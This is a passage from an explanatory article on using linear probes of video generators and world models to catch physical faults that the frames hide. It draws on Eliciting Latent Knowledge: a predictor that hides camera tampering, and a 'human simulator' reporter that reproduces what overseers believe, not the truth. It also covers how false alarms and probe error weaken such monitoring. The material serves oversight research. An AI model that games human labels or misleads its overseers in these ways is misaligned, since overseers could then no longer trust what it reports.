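For the 50-step MDM, p is 0.094 and τ is 0.22, which gives a saving of 6.7%. The simple rule saved 3.4% and the probe 3.6%. Video generators may have more to gain because they fail more often. Raters judged 63% of the CogVideoX-2B videos in Tang's training data implausible, and with a check after 20 of 50 steps, the formula gives a saving of 23%. Achieving that would require a detector that is never wrong and a reliable way to check the finished video.

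### Labels that a viewer could have given

People who rate finished videos, as in the work of Tang and colleagues, can't see a fault that the frames hide. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a more general form of this problem, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor receives camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predicted video can show the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. The predictor must still represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't have predicted the false picture.

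To find out, people could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. They can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters would fit those answers:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

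People judge the training examples correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same ambiguity arises when probing a video world model. Suppose the model receives a robot's commands as well as frames, and the probe is trained on clips that people labeled by whether a ball is behind a box. In those clips, the ball stays wherever it was last seen. In a later clip, the robot reaches behind the box and carries the ball away, hidden in its gripper. A viewer would think the ball is still there. If the probe had learned to detect "a ball went behind this box", it would give the same wrong answer, even if the model's internal state reflected the removal.

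A linear probe is too simple to imitate a viewer's reasoning by itself. It could learn the viewer's conclusion only if the network had already computed something close to it. A model trained to predict frames quite likely does compute this, because inferences from the visible frames help predict the next ones.

Later work has mostly confirmed that labels alone don't resolve the ambiguity. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator ignores much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary more with the state but are no more accurate.

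*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument as theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. If the people giving feedback make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under that feedback reproduces their judgments. If they make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that imitates them. The second theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often. It also doesn't strictly cover ridge regression, which favors the probe with the smallest weights. But small weights favor whatever varies most strongly in the activations, and this could just as well be the viewer's conclusion.

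*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is more hopeful. It shows that the ambiguity disappears if the cases people understand are varied enough. For linear probes this is easy to check. Let w₁ be the weights of a probe for the model's record of the ball and w₂ those of a probe for the viewer's conclusion. The two agree on every clip that viewers judge correctly, so

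(w₁ − w₂) · h = 0

for all activations h from those clips. If these activations cover every direction in the activation space, w₁ and w₂ must be equal and the ambiguity is gone. But then the probes also agree on every clip that would fool a viewer. So if a model encodes both quantities linearly and they ever differ, the clips that people judge correctly can't be varied enough, no matter how many there are.

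Breaking the tie therefore requires labelled examples that would fool a viewer. A simulator can supply them, because it stores the ball's position whether or not the camera sees it. In the robot example, the ball could be behind the box in half the training clips and in the closed gripper in the other half. A probe for the viewer's conclusion would fail on the second half. The probe must then also work on real footage, but the speed and elasticity probes described earlier often needed refitting for a new kind of scene. Refitting requires real clips with known hidden states, which researchers could film with a second camera behind the box, keeping its footage from the model.

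### False alarms when faults are rare

Plausibility benchmarks are split evenly between possible and impossible clips, but most footage an overseer checks will probably be fine. Suppose a model generates 1,000 clips, 10 of them impossible, and a probe classifies 80% of each kind correctly, close to the 81% Esmati and colleagues report for Wan. The probe flags 8 of the 10 impossible clips, but also 198 (20%) of the 990 possible ones. Only 8 of the 206 flagged clips, or about 4%, are impossible.

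In general, if a share p of clips is faulty, the probability that an alarm is real is

s p / [s p + f (1 − p)],

where s is the share of faulty clips that the probe flags and f the share of good clips that it flags. When faults are rare, f matters most. To make half of the alarms real in this example, f would have to fall from 20% to 0.8%.

The floating rule in Ghorbani's study shows the benefit of a low false-alarm rate. On the 50-step MDM, it flagged only about 1.5% of the good motions, though it missed 41% of the floating ones. It flagged 7% of all motions, and 80% of those did float. If floating occurred in 1% of motions instead of 9.4%, the same rates would give about 6 real alarms and 15 false ones per 1,000 motions. That is a much better ratio than the 80% probe gives, although the rule catches fewer of the faults.

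If two probes made independent errors, requiring them to agree would reduce the false alarms in the first example from 198 to about 40, and the correct alarms from 8 to between 6 and 7. Probes that read the same activations probably make many of the same errors, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Pairwise accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a probe would work here, because an overseer usually has a single clip and no matched clip to compare it with.

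Whether 206 alarms are too many depends on how easily a person can check them. If the faults are visible, someone can watch 206 clips instead of 1,000 and still find 8 of the 10 faults. If the frames don't show the fault, watching the clip can't establish whether the alarm is false. The probe is most useful for these hidden faults, but false alarms about them are also the hardest to rule out.

### When the probe and the frames disagree

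Suppose a generated video shows a ball rolling behind a box. The box lifts and the floor is empty, but a probe places the ball where the box stood. There are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe error: the activations contain no ball at that place | Run the probe on similar clips with known answers, including some in which the ball left the scene | The probe reports a ball in clips without one |
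| Rendering error: the last stages that produce the picture lose the ball | Look for the ball in the later layers, the final latent and the decoded frames | The ball is readable up to a certain stage and missing after it |
| Unused trace: the activations contain the ball, but nothing later depends on it | Shift the ball's encoded position, continue the video and compare with random shifts of equal size | The continuation changes no more than with random shifts |
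| State the model uses: later frames depend on the ball although this one omits it | The same shift and comparison | Later events follow the shifted position |

In an example of the last case, a second ball would roll across the seemingly empty floor and bounce off the spot where the probe places the first ball. The frames would mislead a viewer about what happens next, and the probe would give useful warning. If the model doesn't use its trace of the first ball, the frames would be the better guide, because that ball has no further effect on the video. It also matters where the probe is attached. V-JEPA 2's encoder represents a ball in a closed box far more clearly than its predictor's output does, so a probe on the encoder could lead an overseer to believe the predictions account for the ball when they mostly leave it out.

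The check for probe error should come first because it takes the least effort and, at the rates in the example above, probe error is by far the most common explanation. The clips with known answers should resemble the ones that caused the alarm, because a probe with high average accuracy on a benchmark can still have a high error rate on one kind of scene.

A rendering error can arise in the decoder or in the transformer's last layers. To test the decoder alone, researchers can encode a simulated clip of a similar ball and decode it again. If the ball disappears from this clip too, the decoder is at fault. If the ball remains, they can compare the model's provisional estimates across denoising steps. A ball that appears in an early estimate and vanishes from a later one was lost during denoising, and an overseer watching the estimates could have seen this without a probe.

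The hardest part is telling whether the model uses the state that a probe finds. If shifting the probed position changes later events to match, and random shifts do not, that is good evidence of use. If later events don't change, the question stays open, because in the small models trained on Rayworld, probes could read positions but not edit them. Extending the video without a shift is a weaker test. A ball that reappears where the probe located it suggests that the model used the stored position, but the model could also have worked out the position again from the early frames.

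These interventions require access to the model's weights and several extra runs per clip, so nobody could do them for every alarm. Researchers would have to test each probe in advance on staged disagreements where they know the ball's position, then tell the overseer what share of those disagreements each explanation accounted for.
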